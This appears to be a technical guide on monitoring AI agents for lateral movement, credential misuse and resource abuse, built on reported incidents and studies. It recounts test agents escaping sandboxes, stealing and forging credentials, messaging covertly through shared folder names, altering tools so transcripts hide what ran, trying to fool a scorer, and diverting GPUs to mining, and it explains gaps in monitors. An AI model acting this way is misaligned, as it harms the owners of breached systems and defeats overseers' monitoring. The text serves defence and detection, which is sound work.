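In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, describes how they got in. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model, and had to write working attacks on flawed programs in the ExploitGym benchmark. OpenAI kept them in sandboxes that had no direct internet access but shared a server for downloading software packages.

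The agents exploited flaws in the package server to reach the internet. They took over an application that a customer of another cloud company was running, and found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. They then uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's processing machines disclose secrets and run commands.

They ran code on 41 of those production machines, gained full administrator rights on at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging service. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters, groups of machines the company manages together.

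Hugging Face detected the intrusion by correlating several security signals from its own telemetry, which it sorts with a language model, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The first command ran on a Hugging Face machine on Saturday, July 11, and the company shut the agents out on Monday, July 13. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, in which the last recovered action came about 46 hours after the first command. The weekend may have slowed the response, because Hugging Face has changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

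Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by matching the company's platform logs with logs from a sandbox that the agents had used. They needed a language model to work through so many, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the material looked like an attack, so they used an open model on their own machines. Anyone planning to investigate incidents with a language model should test it on real attack logs beforehand.

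OpenAI had evidence of trouble two weeks before the intrusion. Three alerts drew responders to the agents' activity.

| Alert at OpenAI | What responders found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27: a port sweep | Test agents were exchanging messages through the package server and using it to reach other parts of the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5: the package server had failed | An unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level control | Rebuilt the server, then resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
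| July 19: unusual identity-related calls | Activity from another ExploitGym test | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The port-scan detector flagged a scan on June 27, and responders correctly traced it to an approved test. That identified the agents, but the test's approval did not cover the rest of the network.

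During the delay on July 19 between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store and gained administrator rights on the machine hosting the package server. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in only on July 20, nine days after the first command there. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face recognised two of these credentials as ones it had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the host name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, which in graph terms made them two nodes common to both companies' records.

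OpenAI says the monitor it now runs on its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company judged its own system after the event, and outside investigators have not confirmed its claim.

### Agents that pass access to one another

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, so their counts are estimates. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

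The agents left messages for one another in the names of folders they created on the package server, which all of them could use, so they didn't need to connect directly. A graph of direct contacts would have shown each agent contacting its usual package server, though far more often than normal. The monitor should therefore add an edge between two agents when one reads what the other has written to shared storage, unless they are supposed to work together through that storage.

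The agents used this message board to share access as well as ideas. One agent found the 14 users' credentials and posted them for the others. Later, an agent running on GPT-5.6 took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Monitoring only this agent would show a valid credential with no sign of where it came from.

The agents' joint behaviour was easier to spot. After one agent showed it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. When many agents with different tasks start contacting the same unfamiliar service within hours, their tasks are unlikely to be the reason. Counting new agents per host, as well as new hosts per agent, would reveal this pattern.

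Wijk and colleagues also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered how their tools ran, so that the transcript showed one command while the tools executed another. The cases the researchers noticed were small tests, but larger deceptions would have been harder to find. Kernel events recorded outside the agent's sandbox can be used to check the transcript, as long as the agent can't reach the program that collects them.

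Much of this seems to have started when agents could not complete a task. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet OpenAI reports that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Yang and colleagues' simulated agents also turned to more powerful tools after errors. An agent that has failed at the same step for hours deserves closer monitoring, even if everything it has done so far is in scope.

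OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online, while the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The behaviour counts as lateral movement under either explanation, and neither involves an outside attacker.

### Three organisations that Anthropic's models entered

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026), the tests were meant to run in isolated, fictional environments, but a misconfiguration let the models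 reach production infrastructure. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype.

The evidence came from the test transcripts. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and identified six that were affected, or about one in 23,500.

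Discovery took far longer than at Hugging Face. The earliest intrusions dated from April, and Anthropic disclosed them on July 30. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Clear evidence of an intrusion can therefore remain unnoticed in a transcript for months if nobody searches for it.

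The scope of a security test is unusually easy to define because its designers know which machines the agent is supposed to attack. A rule that checked every connection against a list of those machines could have raised an alert at the first outside contact, without a baseline or a language model. The list has to identify the machines themselves, not just the company, because a company name invented for the test may also belong to a real website.

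All of these intrusions happened in security tests, where attacking computers was part of the job and OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how often an office agent would do the same. But OpenAI also describes similar behaviour outside such tests. In May, an agent that had been asked to complete a spreadsheet could not open the linked files, so it tried unsuccessfully to get internet access by attacking the package server.

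### Movement with valid tokens

When an agent moves from one server to another on an office network, it opens a connection that a sensor between them can record. Cloud services remove much of this evidence. The agent may call the same public address to reach a test folder or another department's database, without leaving the machine it started on. The calls differ in the access token, a temporary credential sent with each one, and in the resource name inside the encrypted request.

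Network monitoring can miss lateral movement that uses stolen credentials, as the Hugging Face intrusion shows. An agent used a stolen credential to get a list of about 54 clusters from the company's access-management tool. It had no need to scan for them, so a port-scan detector would not have noticed. Agents also used a stolen key to enrol an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network. After that, a rule that trusted internal addresses would have accepted traffic from the intruders' machine.

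The evidence is then mostly in identity and audit logs.

| Log | What it shows about movement |
|---|---|
| Sign-in and token records | Which identity received a token, for which account, and from which machine |
| Secret-store records | Which identity read which stored password or key |
| Cloud audit logs | Which account called which project or resource, and whether the call succeeded |
| Cluster audit logs | New workloads, and reads of the cluster's stored secrets |
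| Private-network records | New devices, and the credential that enrolled them |

Secret-store records deserve particular attention because they can give early warning of lateral movement. Each key an agent reads is a possible edge to another system, and the monitor can add that edge to the graph before the agent uses the key. An agent that normally reads two secrets per task and suddenly reads 956 has acquired many possible edges, even if it never uses them.

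Google Cloud's detectors for hosted agents use some of these sources. One checks the agent's logs for horizontal or vertical port scanning. Another uses administrative audit logs to report when an agent's service account makes an unauthorised call to an outside project. As with the self-inspection detector, "unauthorised" means that the account lacked permission, not that the call fell outside the task. A further detector reports unusual token requests to the metadata server, which supplies tokens to programs on a cloud machine. Ordinary programs use it too, so a request alone is weak evidence.

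All three findings have Low severity by default. That is reasonable for a single finding, but a port scan from an agent whose task doesn't involve scanning deserves prompt investigation, as the alert of June 27 showed. Google Cloud also reports commands that search a container for cloud credentials, private keys or passwords. If such a search comes shortly before a call to another project, the two findings together show the likely route into that project.

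When an agent steals a valid token, the sign-in service has a record of issuing it to a different machine from the one now using it. The monitor can check the identity logs for this mismatch, and the company can reduce the risk by using tokens that expire quickly or work only on the machine that received them.

A forged token has no record of issue. At OpenAI, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its tokens and made administrator tokens, which the server accepted because the signatures were genuine. To detect this, the monitor has to match every token a service accepts with a record of its issue, which requires a unique ID in each token and a complete log from the issuing service. If the log is complete and a token has no match, the company should assume that someone has the signing key and replace it, because the agent could still make another token if the company only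 cancelled that one.

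## Recognising resource abuse

An agent can abuse its machine's resources without sending data out, gaining new rights or moving to another machine. A monitor can rarely detect this abuse from usage figures alone, because authorised work can use just as much. It also needs information on which job used the resources, who requested the job and what the job was for.

### What an agent can waste or divert

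| Resource | Unit | Where the monitor finds the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Core-hours | The kernel's accounts for each process |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) | GPU-hours | The GPU driver, the job scheduler |
| Memory | Gigabyte-hours | The kernel's accounts for each process |
| Storage | Gigabyte-months | The file system, the cloud bill |
| Bandwidth | Gigabytes sent and received | Network events, the cloud bill |
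| Model tokens | Input and output tokens | The agent's runtime, the model provider's usage records |
| Paid services | Calls, or money | The service's billing records |

Stored files and rented cloud machines keep costing money after the agent has stopped, so the monitor should also check what an agent leaves behind.

*Diversion* means using a resource for a purpose its owner did not authorise, such as mining cryptocurrency or training a stranger's model. Somebody usually profits from it, and that person is a good lead for an investigation.

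A *runaway loop* profits nobody. The agent repeats a step that keeps failing, and the cost grows faster than the number of steps because the runtime sends the whole conversation back to the model each time. If each step adds k tokens, then n steps send about

k × n × (n + 1) / 2

input tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens per step, 100 steps send about 5 million tokens and 200 steps about 20 million. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, but a loop that runs all night can still be expensive. Limits on tool calls and tokens will stop it eventually. A run of calls with the same inputs and the same error reveals it sooner.

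Attackers can also cause such loops. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers steered agents into long chains of tool calls, or made them reason for longer, to run up costs.

*Denial of service* means using so much of a shared resource that others can't work. An agent that opens thousands of connections to a test server may cost its owner almost nothing and still stop a whole team from working. The agent's resource use can look modest, so the monitor also needs the server's error counts and response times. A requested load test would produce the same figures.

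### The signals of cryptomining

A cryptocurrency miner repeatedly runs a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number, until a result falls below a target. One machine rarely succeeds, so most miners join a pool, which divides the work and shares the reward. GPUs are useful for mining many currencies, but Monero suits ordinary processors, so a laptop or a build server can mine it.

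Miners receive this work through a protocol called *Stratum*. The miner connects to the pool and identifies itself, often with the address of the wallet to be paid. For as long as the connection lasts, the pool sends jobs and the miner returns results that prove it has been working. The messages are small, so comparing outbound volume with a baseline won't reveal them.

In its original form, the mining protocol Stratum sends recognisable commands in plain text, which a network sensor can match. If the miner encrypts the connection, the sensor records only a long-lasting connection with small messages, much like that of a chat program. The monitor can still compare the destination address with a list of known pools, unless a relay hides the pool's address.

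Google Cloud has a detector, still in Preview, for processes in an agent's container that communicate over Stratum. Stratum traffic is probably the strongest single signal of mining because few tasks give an agent a reason to use the protocol.

*Known mining programs* are easy to find if nobody has disguised them. The monitor compares the name and hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) of each program that runs with a list of known miners. Google Cloud's detectors for malicious programs also show whether a program was in the agent's original software, was modified while the agent was running, or arrived later, which helps to establish the cause. A miner in the original software suggests a compromised build process. If the miner arrived later, it makes sense to check what the agent installed.

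*Steady high load without a matching job* is the signal that depends least on recognising the miner. The GPU driver reports how busy each GPU is and which processes are using it, and the monitor checks whether any known job accounts for the load.

### Forty-three applications with hidden miners

Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Space is My Zone* that cryptocurrency miners work hard to hide. The researchers collected 972,546 public applications from three platforms that host AI models and found mining code in 43 of them, or about one in 22,600. Hugging Face hosted 42 of these and Replicate hosted one. The most common mining program was XMRig, in 22 applications, and the most common currency was Monero, in 14.

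The application on Replicate offered to enlarge images. It also contained a mining program, set to run on expensive A100 GPUs, and a tool that hid the mining process from lists of running programs. Replicate charges users for computing time, so anyone who used the application there would also have paid for the mining.

Gu and colleagues describe ten of the applications in detail. Four had renamed the mining program, for example to "python" or "jupyter", which are normal names on a machine used for AI work, so a check on names alone would miss them. Two started mining while the platform was still building the application, before any monitor of the running application could start. Another had no miner in its own code and fetched a ready-made mining container. All three platforms let applications connect to any outside address over the standard web ports, so blocking unusual ports would not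 stop a miner whose pool accepts connections on the standard ones.

Developers put this code there, and no agent chose to mine. The study is therefore evidence of how miners hide, but it provides little evidence of how often agents run them. Gu and colleagues do not explain how they detected the miners, and they could examine only public applications, so there may well be more than 43.

### Why high load alone fails

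Suppose the monitor raises an alert whenever an agent keeps the processors above 90% for half an hour. Dana's agent will trigger the alert whenever it compiles a large project, and an agent that trains models will trigger it every day. Looking for compilers does not help much either. Google Cloud has a detector that flags compilers started in an agent's container, because attackers may build their tools there, but building software is much of what a coding agent does.

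Other records are more useful for telling this work from mining.

| Field | Compiling | Training a model | Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | High for minutes | High for hours, often with dips | High for hours, nearly flat |
| Files written | Finished programs | Saved copies of the model | Almost none |
| Network | Package downloads, mostly at the start | Training data from storage | Small messages for as long as it runs |
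| Job | A user's request | An entry in the job scheduler | None, or a false one |

These patterns are typical but have many exceptions. A scientific simulation can run at a steady load for a day and write one small file, and a miner can keep its load low to avoid attention.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on training a coding agent called ROME, describes GPU demand that peaks when a new batch of practice tasks starts, then falls until only a few slow tasks are still running, leaving many GPUs underused. A cryptocurrency miner that ran only during these dips would make the load steadier without raising its peak, so a threshold set above normal peaks would never detect it.

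### Reconciling use with registered jobs

A better method is to add up the resources the agent's machines used and subtract what known jobs account for.

A machine's eight GPUs are busy for a total of 80 GPU-hours in one day, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. The job register lists a training run on four GPUs for 12 hours (48 GPU-hours) and an evaluation on two GPUs for 6 hours (12 GPU-hours).

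80 used − (48 + 12) registered = 20 to explain

The monitor then looks up which processes used the GPUs outside the registered jobs. The training run took two hours longer than planned, which explains 8 GPU-hours. Dana tried out a model on one GPU for two hours without registering the job, which explains another 2. The last 10 come from a process called "python" that the agent's shell started at night and that used one GPU for ten hours. No request covers this process, so it is the one to investigate as possible abuse.

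Some difference is normal, because people forget to register jobs and estimates of their length are rough. A company can use past months to work out its usual difference and investigate days that exceed it.

Both figures have to measure the same thing. Schedulers and cloud bills often count the hours a job *reserved* a GPU, while the driver counts the hours the GPU was *busy*. If the two jobs reserved 60 GPU-hours but used only 45, the unexplained use is 35 GPU-hours, not 20.

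Reconciliation also fails if the miner runs inside a registered job, because its hours then count as the job's. The monitor can check for this by measuring the job's progress. If a training run normally processes 10,000 examples per GPU-hour and now processes 7,500, something else may be using a quarter of the computing time, although slow storage could have the same effect. If an agent can register its own jobs, it can register its mining as one, so the register should accept entries only from a person or from a scheduler that the agent can't alter.

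The same subtraction works for tokens. If the model provider bills 9 million tokens and the agents' runtimes recorded 7 million, somebody may be using the company's key for the other 2 million. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

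However, attackers do not always want tokens. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes attacks on AI gateways, which are servers that pass requests on to models. These attackers also wanted to mine cryptocurrency, which uses processor time but no tokens, so a company that reconciles only its token bill could miss it.

### The ROME case

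*Let It Flow* describes the best-known case of an agent apparently mining cryptocurrency on its own. The agent's developers, who are affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, were training agents on tasks with real tools, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe or reach resources on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptomining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured firewall or an outside break-in, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

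The developers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system telemetry and the agent's training records. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the agent was calling tools and running code. They checked the logs for those episodes and found that the agent had started the tool calls and code that led to the traffic. This is the same method used to join Dana's upload to her request. Without it, the firewall would have identified only the servers.

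They report that, in one instance, the agent set up a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard tool for logging in to another computer. A reverse tunnel starts from the inside and lets somebody at the other end send traffic back in, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. They also observed GPU capacity being diverted from training to cryptocurrency mining, which raised their costs.

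The prompts contained no request for tunnelling or mining, and the tasks required neither. The developers conclude that the behaviour arose spontaneously, as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. They appear to mean that the agent did both while pursuing its reward, although no one had trained it to mine.

The published evidence for that conclusion is thin. The report's account of the incident doesn't identify the mining program or the wallet, and it gives no commands, log extracts, duration or GPU-hours. It doesn't say whether the mining earned anything or who controlled the machine at the other end of the tunnel. The team's sandbox system is supposed to restrict each sandbox's network access, but the account doesn't explain how the traffic got out. The developers mention a statistical analysis of their logs but publish no counts from it.

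It is also unclear which model was acting. The developers blame reinforcement learning, but they describe the incident in their section on preparing training data. They say elsewhere that stronger models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, generated many of the practice runs that ROME learned from.

*sfv s shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the model had tried to copy itself out of Alibaba's systems. A reader replied that the agent may instead have installed a malicious software package. The reader argued that a tunnel into Alibaba Cloud is of little use to an agent already running there, but very useful to an outside attacker who wants to look around. This explanation is plausible because installing a package is a tool call, so a miner inside the package would have started during an episode, and the alert times would have matched just as well. The matching times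 show that the agent's actions set off the traffic, but not that the model chose to mine. Full command lines and process records would probably settle the question by showing whether the agent typed the mining command or an installer started it.

Press reports were less cautious. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) presented the agent as having escaped, and The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) described its mining as spontaneous. The cause remains unknown. The model may have chosen to mine, or a malicious package may have started the mining.

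The incident is easier to classify than to explain. If the developers' description is accurate, somebody or something used their GPUs for a purpose they had not authorised, which is resource abuse under either explanation. The firewall detected the activity before it showed up in the training figures, which suggests that the diverted share was small or that nobody was comparing computing time with training progress.

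### When an outsider borrows the agent

In the ROME case, the mining did not match any task. Diversion is harder to detect when the agent is carrying out a request from someone who had no right to make it. Zeng and colleagues call this agent resource hijacking. It is another version of the confused deputy problem, because the attacker never obtains the GPU or the key but gets the agent to use it on the attacker's behalf.

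ResourceHijackBench contains 300 attack scenarios with three prompts each. A language model wrote the scenarios, each of which specifies a resource, its normal use and the attacker's goal. The agents ran in isolated environments with simulated resources. Logs recorded what each agent did, because an agent may claim to have finished a job it never started. Fixed rules decided most clear cases, and a language model judged the rest.

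The benchmark defines resources broadly, in six categories. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in two agent programs, OpenClaw and Codex, and in OpenClaw with ResGate, the team's defence.

| Category | Examples | OpenClaw | Codex | OpenClaw with ResGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | GPUs, memory, storage, bandwidth | 76.9 | 57.1 | 12.7 |
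| Condition | API keys, access tokens, permissions | 92.0 | 92.7 | 32.7 |
| Energy | Model quotas, running time, cloud budgets | 93.9 | 79.6 | 19.3 |
| Social and symbolic | Official accounts, a maintainer's identity | 85.3 | 64.0 | 6.0 |
| Information and knowledge | Private code, internal documents | 87.3 | 78.7 | 58.7 |
| Interaction | Team chat, company email, approval workflows | 68.9 | 61.5 | 12.0 |
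| Average | | 84.1 | 72.3 | 23.6 |

Only the material and energy categories, and paid services accessed with a key, fit this monitor's definition of resource abuse. Taking private documents would usually count as exfiltration.

Other models in OpenClaw did little better. The average was 89.6% with GPT-5.5, 82.8% with Qwen3.8-Max and 70.0% with Gemini-3.5-Flash. In 83.3% of the failed attacks on Gemini, the agent never used the resource. It refused on safety grounds in only 4.8%, so its lower average is not a sign of better judgement.

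Attacks on the same resources succeeded far more often when the attacker asked the agent to use the resource for them (70.0% to 89.6%, depending on the model) than when the attacker asked it to hand over the resource or the means to control it (3.4% to 7.6%). The agents had evidently learned not to give away access, but not to check whom they were using it for.

Zeng and colleagues also tested this outside the simulation, on agents they had set up themselves. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an agent evaluated a model for a stranger through its own paid connection without revealing the access key. In a group on the workplace chat service Lark, another agent fine-tuned a model for an outsider on its owner's GPU.

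The success rates partly reflect missing information rather than poor judgement by the model. In the undefended tests, the agent received the attacker's prompt with no verified information about who had sent it, and a request to fine-tune a model is reasonable if it comes from the owner.

### Ownership and purpose

ResGate supplies the missing information. A small language model reads the request and identifies the resource and the kind of use, such as checking its status, consuming it or transferring it. A fixed program then looks up the requester's verified identity in a list of who may do what. Claims in the request, such as "I am authorised", do not affect the result. With ResGate, agents completed 89.3% of legitimate tasks, compared with 90.4% without it. Two of the three existing defences tested reduced the attack success rate to between 55% and 57%, but agents then completed only about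 65% of legitimate tasks. The third barely changed the attack success rate.

The test favoured ResGate because identity alone separated attacks from legitimate tasks. Every attack came from an anonymous requester, who was allowed only to check a resource's status, and every legitimate task came from an owner with full permissions. The attacks that got through did so because the language model failed to identify the resources they would use. ResGate also extracts the purpose of each request but does not use it in the decision, so it would not stop an employee who is allowed to use the GPU from training a model for a friend.

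A monitor cannot detect hijacking from usage figures. For example, an agent might run two fine-tuning jobs, one for the company's support desk and one for a stranger who wrote to it in a shared chat. Both jobs use the same program and account, and both put the same load on one GPU for six hours. Reconciliation does not help either, because the agent may register both jobs correctly, and both then count towards the explained hours.

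As well as each job's name and length, the job register should therefore record the verified identity of the requester, the owner of the resource, the project, and where the results will go. The monitor can check most of these additional details without judging anyone's motives. A requester from outside the company, or a finished model sent to an account the company does not own, is a good reason to stop the job and ask.

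Access to a resource doesn't establish who owns it. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that an agent under test searched for cryptocurrency accounts whose secret recovery phrases were public, and took money from one to pay a transaction fee. Anyone with the phrase could have spent that money, but it still belonged to someone else.

Purpose is harder to verify than ownership because an authorised employee can describe a private project as company work. The monitor can compare the stated project with the data the job reads and where it sends its results, and flag a mismatch. If everything matches, only someone who knows the project can say whether the company wanted the work done, so large jobs should need that person's approval before they start.

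## Assigning a category when the evidence fits several

The four threats produce overlapping signals, so a monitor that can record only one category per case will often record the wrong one. Copying a file to another machine is data exfiltration if the machine belongs to a stranger, but more likely lateral movement if it is a company server outside the task's scope. A stolen login key could point to any of the four categories, because the agent could use it to send out data, gain privileges, enter another server or run jobs on somebody else's cloud account.

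Several categories can still fit after behavior is mapped to ATT&CK. According to *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), one technique can serve several tactics, and closely related techniques often rely on the same low-level operations. Knowing which tool the agent used isn't enough to identify the category either. In *SkillAtlas* (2026), a library of 3,014 risky cases involving agents' add-on skills, the agent used a shell or process tool in 81% of exfiltration cases and 76% of cases where it destroyed data. A single set of alerts can also span categories, as in the ROME case, where the firewall flagged both internal network probes and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

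### One label, four scores or a sequence of labels

A *forced single choice* gives the whole case one label. *Independent scores* measure the case against each category separately, so it can score high on several or on none. A *sequence of labels* gives each event its own label, in the order the events happened.

Suppose Dana asks her agent to find out why a test fails. The agent runs the test, reads a login key in her home folder, uses the key to log in to the payroll server, and copies a payroll file to a host that the monitor can't identify. The scores below are illustrative and run from 0 to 1.

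| Event | Exfiltration | Escalation | Lateral movement | Resource abuse | Label in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the test | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Benign |
| Reads a login key | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Unknown |
| Logs in to the payroll server | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 | Lateral movement |
| Copies a payroll file to an unidentified host | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | Data exfiltration |
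| Highest score in the session | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |

When the categories are scored independently, lateral movement and data exfiltration both meet the cut-off of 0.5. Security staff have to respond to both by closing the session on the payroll server and finding out who received the file.

When the monitor must choose a single category, evidence for one category counts against the others. One simple method divides each score by the sum of all four, which is 2.0 here, so lateral movement drops from 0.9 to 0.45 and exfiltration from 0.6 to 0.3. If the monitor picks the top category, it records only lateral movement, and the staff who respond may never look for the file. If it keeps the cut-off of 0.5, it assigns no category, because the session contains evidence of more than one threat.

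The sequence preserves the order of events, so staff can see that the agent had the key before it logged in and that they need to replace the key. But each event still gets only one category, and the label on the copy hides the possibility that the file went to another company machine. The monitor should therefore keep all four scores for every event, in order. If staff need a single heading to sort a queue, they can use the category with the highest score, as long as the other scores stay in the record.

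"Benign" means the monitor has evidence that the activity was permitted and harmless, such as Dana's request to look into the test. "Unknown" means the evidence doesn't yet support a conclusion. All four scores can be low in either case, so the monitor has to store the label separately from the scores. A classifier needs the "benign" option to avoid calling every permitted upload a threat. If it has no "unknown" option, it must assign the reading of the key to whichever category scores slightly higher. The monitor can also revise an "unknown" later, for example by relabeling the reading of the key as preparation for lateral movement once the agent has logged in to the payroll server.

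The preparatory steps of an attack are hard to label in training data. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) explains that labelling every step of a malicious task as harmful confuses the purpose of the task with the harm of a single action, while labelling the early steps as benign understates the risk. It therefore labels as harmful only the steps that carry out the attack or are harmful in themselves, and tests separately whether a detector can predict harm in later steps.

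*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for checking agents' behaviour, first decides whether a run was safe. If the run was unsafe, it labels how the agent failed, what harm could result and what caused the risk. This keeps the cause separate from the effect, but an unsafe run misjudged as safe gets no labels. Existing guard models may not produce such detailed labels. The original *AgentDoG* (2026) tested several but reports no results for them because they followed the required format too poorly.

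*Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) describes an ordered scheme that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense uses for software flaws. Each flaw has one slot for the technique that exploits it, one for the direct impact, and one for any further impact that the direct impact makes possible. A similar record of Dana's session would list the stolen key, the login and the copied file.

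Labelling each event can work well, at least for broad categories. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers), reports that the LogPrécis model assigned ATT&CK tactics to individual commands with over 90% accuracy. In a different test, GPT-4 assigned the more detailed techniques with 72% accuracy. Honeypots receive very little legitimate work, so high accuracy on honeypot data is weak evidence of how well a model recognises benign commands.

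### Rules, trained models and language models

The scores and labels can come from any of three types of classifier.

| Classifier | What it needs | What it costs | How it typically errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A person to write each rule and keep its lists current | Microseconds per event, plus upkeep | Misses attacks that nobody has described, and flags authorised work |
| Trained model | Labelled examples, for each category if it is to name one | Labelling at the start, then little per session | Learns the tasks or agents in its training data instead of the attacks |
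| Language model | The record, the task and definitions of the categories | Seconds and up to about a cent per alert | Accepts a harmless explanation for a real attack |

*A fixed rule* assigns a preset category when a specific condition is met, such as "a process communicates over Stratum". *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested rules and other detectors in a simulated company with 200 people and 26 types of attack. The simulation covers staff accounts, services and containers in general and does not focus on AI agents. A set of 29 simple patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A larger set of rules, with exceptions for normal activity, found 60% with 62 false alarms a day.

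Those exceptions did not help with new attacks. In a separate comparison, the tuned rules found 85% of attacks of the types that existed when Canale tuned them, but only 22% of attacks of ten types he added later.

*A trained model* learns from past sessions that people have collected and labeled. A program converts each session into numbers, and a training algorithm looks for patterns that separate the labels. The model can then score a new session converted the same way. Training it to assign one of the four categories requires examples of each, and a company may have very few.

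A language model can read the alert, the events behind it and the user's request, then return a label with its reasons. It needs context but no labelled examples. In Canale's tests, the models took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert and cost between $0.0008 and $0.009 per call. They closed about 90% of the false alarms they received. But of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, the models left 12 to 17 with no open alert, so analysts would never have known about them. The models cited only events that were in the record, but drew the wrong conclusions about these attacks.

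### What a trained detector learns from tool calls

A trained model's results depend heavily on its input and on how its developers divide the data into training and test sets. Zavrak (2026) measured both effects in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. The main data set, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions covering 80 tasks, such as managing files and searching the web. In the attacked sessions, someone had altered the inputs of the agent's tool calls, the responses, or both. The detectors only had to classify sessions as attacked or harmless, without assigning a threat category.

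One version of the detector used only metadata: the tool names, a number derived from each call's inputs, and the length of each response. Another used the text of the inputs and responses, which a small language model turned into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

Zavrak also split the sessions into training and test data in two ways. A random split can put sessions from the same task in both sets, so a detector can do well by recognising the task. A task-disjoint split keeps all sessions from one task together, so the test contains only unfamiliar tasks.

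The table gives the results as AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing).

| What the detector read | Random split | Task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Metadata seems nearly good enough to use with the random split, but its score drops by 25.8 points on unfamiliar tasks, to not much better than guessing. The task-disjoint column is the better guide because agents constantly get new tasks. Anyone buying a trained detector should ask how its developers split the data.

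The choice of model mattered less than the choice of features. All four neural networks that read content had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.92 on unfamiliar tasks. XGBoost, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975. It found 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. At that rate, a team that runs 200 harmless tasks a day would get about 14 false alarms.

One of the neural networks detected 87% of the attacks that altered both inputs and responses, and 82% of those that altered only responses. It detected only 37% of the attacks that altered only inputs. The 37% figure comes from just 57 sessions, but it shows a serious weakness in this monitor, because changing one file path or recipient may be enough to send data to a stranger. A fixed rule that compares each destination with an approved list could catch that change.

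The detector would probably do worse in practice. The attacked sessions all came from one language model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless ones came from eight, and Zavrak acknowledges that a detector could partly be recognising that model's writing style. On ATBench, a more varied set of 999 sessions, the best AUROC was 0.784, even though the same tasks could appear in both the training and test data. The detector also reads only the first 512 characters of each input or response, so it would miss a planted instruction further down a long web page. It classifies a session only after it has ended, which is useful for an investigation but too late to stop an upload.

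Labelling need not take a huge amount of work. One network reached an AUROC of 0.80 on RAS-Eval with a tenth of the labels and 0.94 with all of them.

### ADR at Uber

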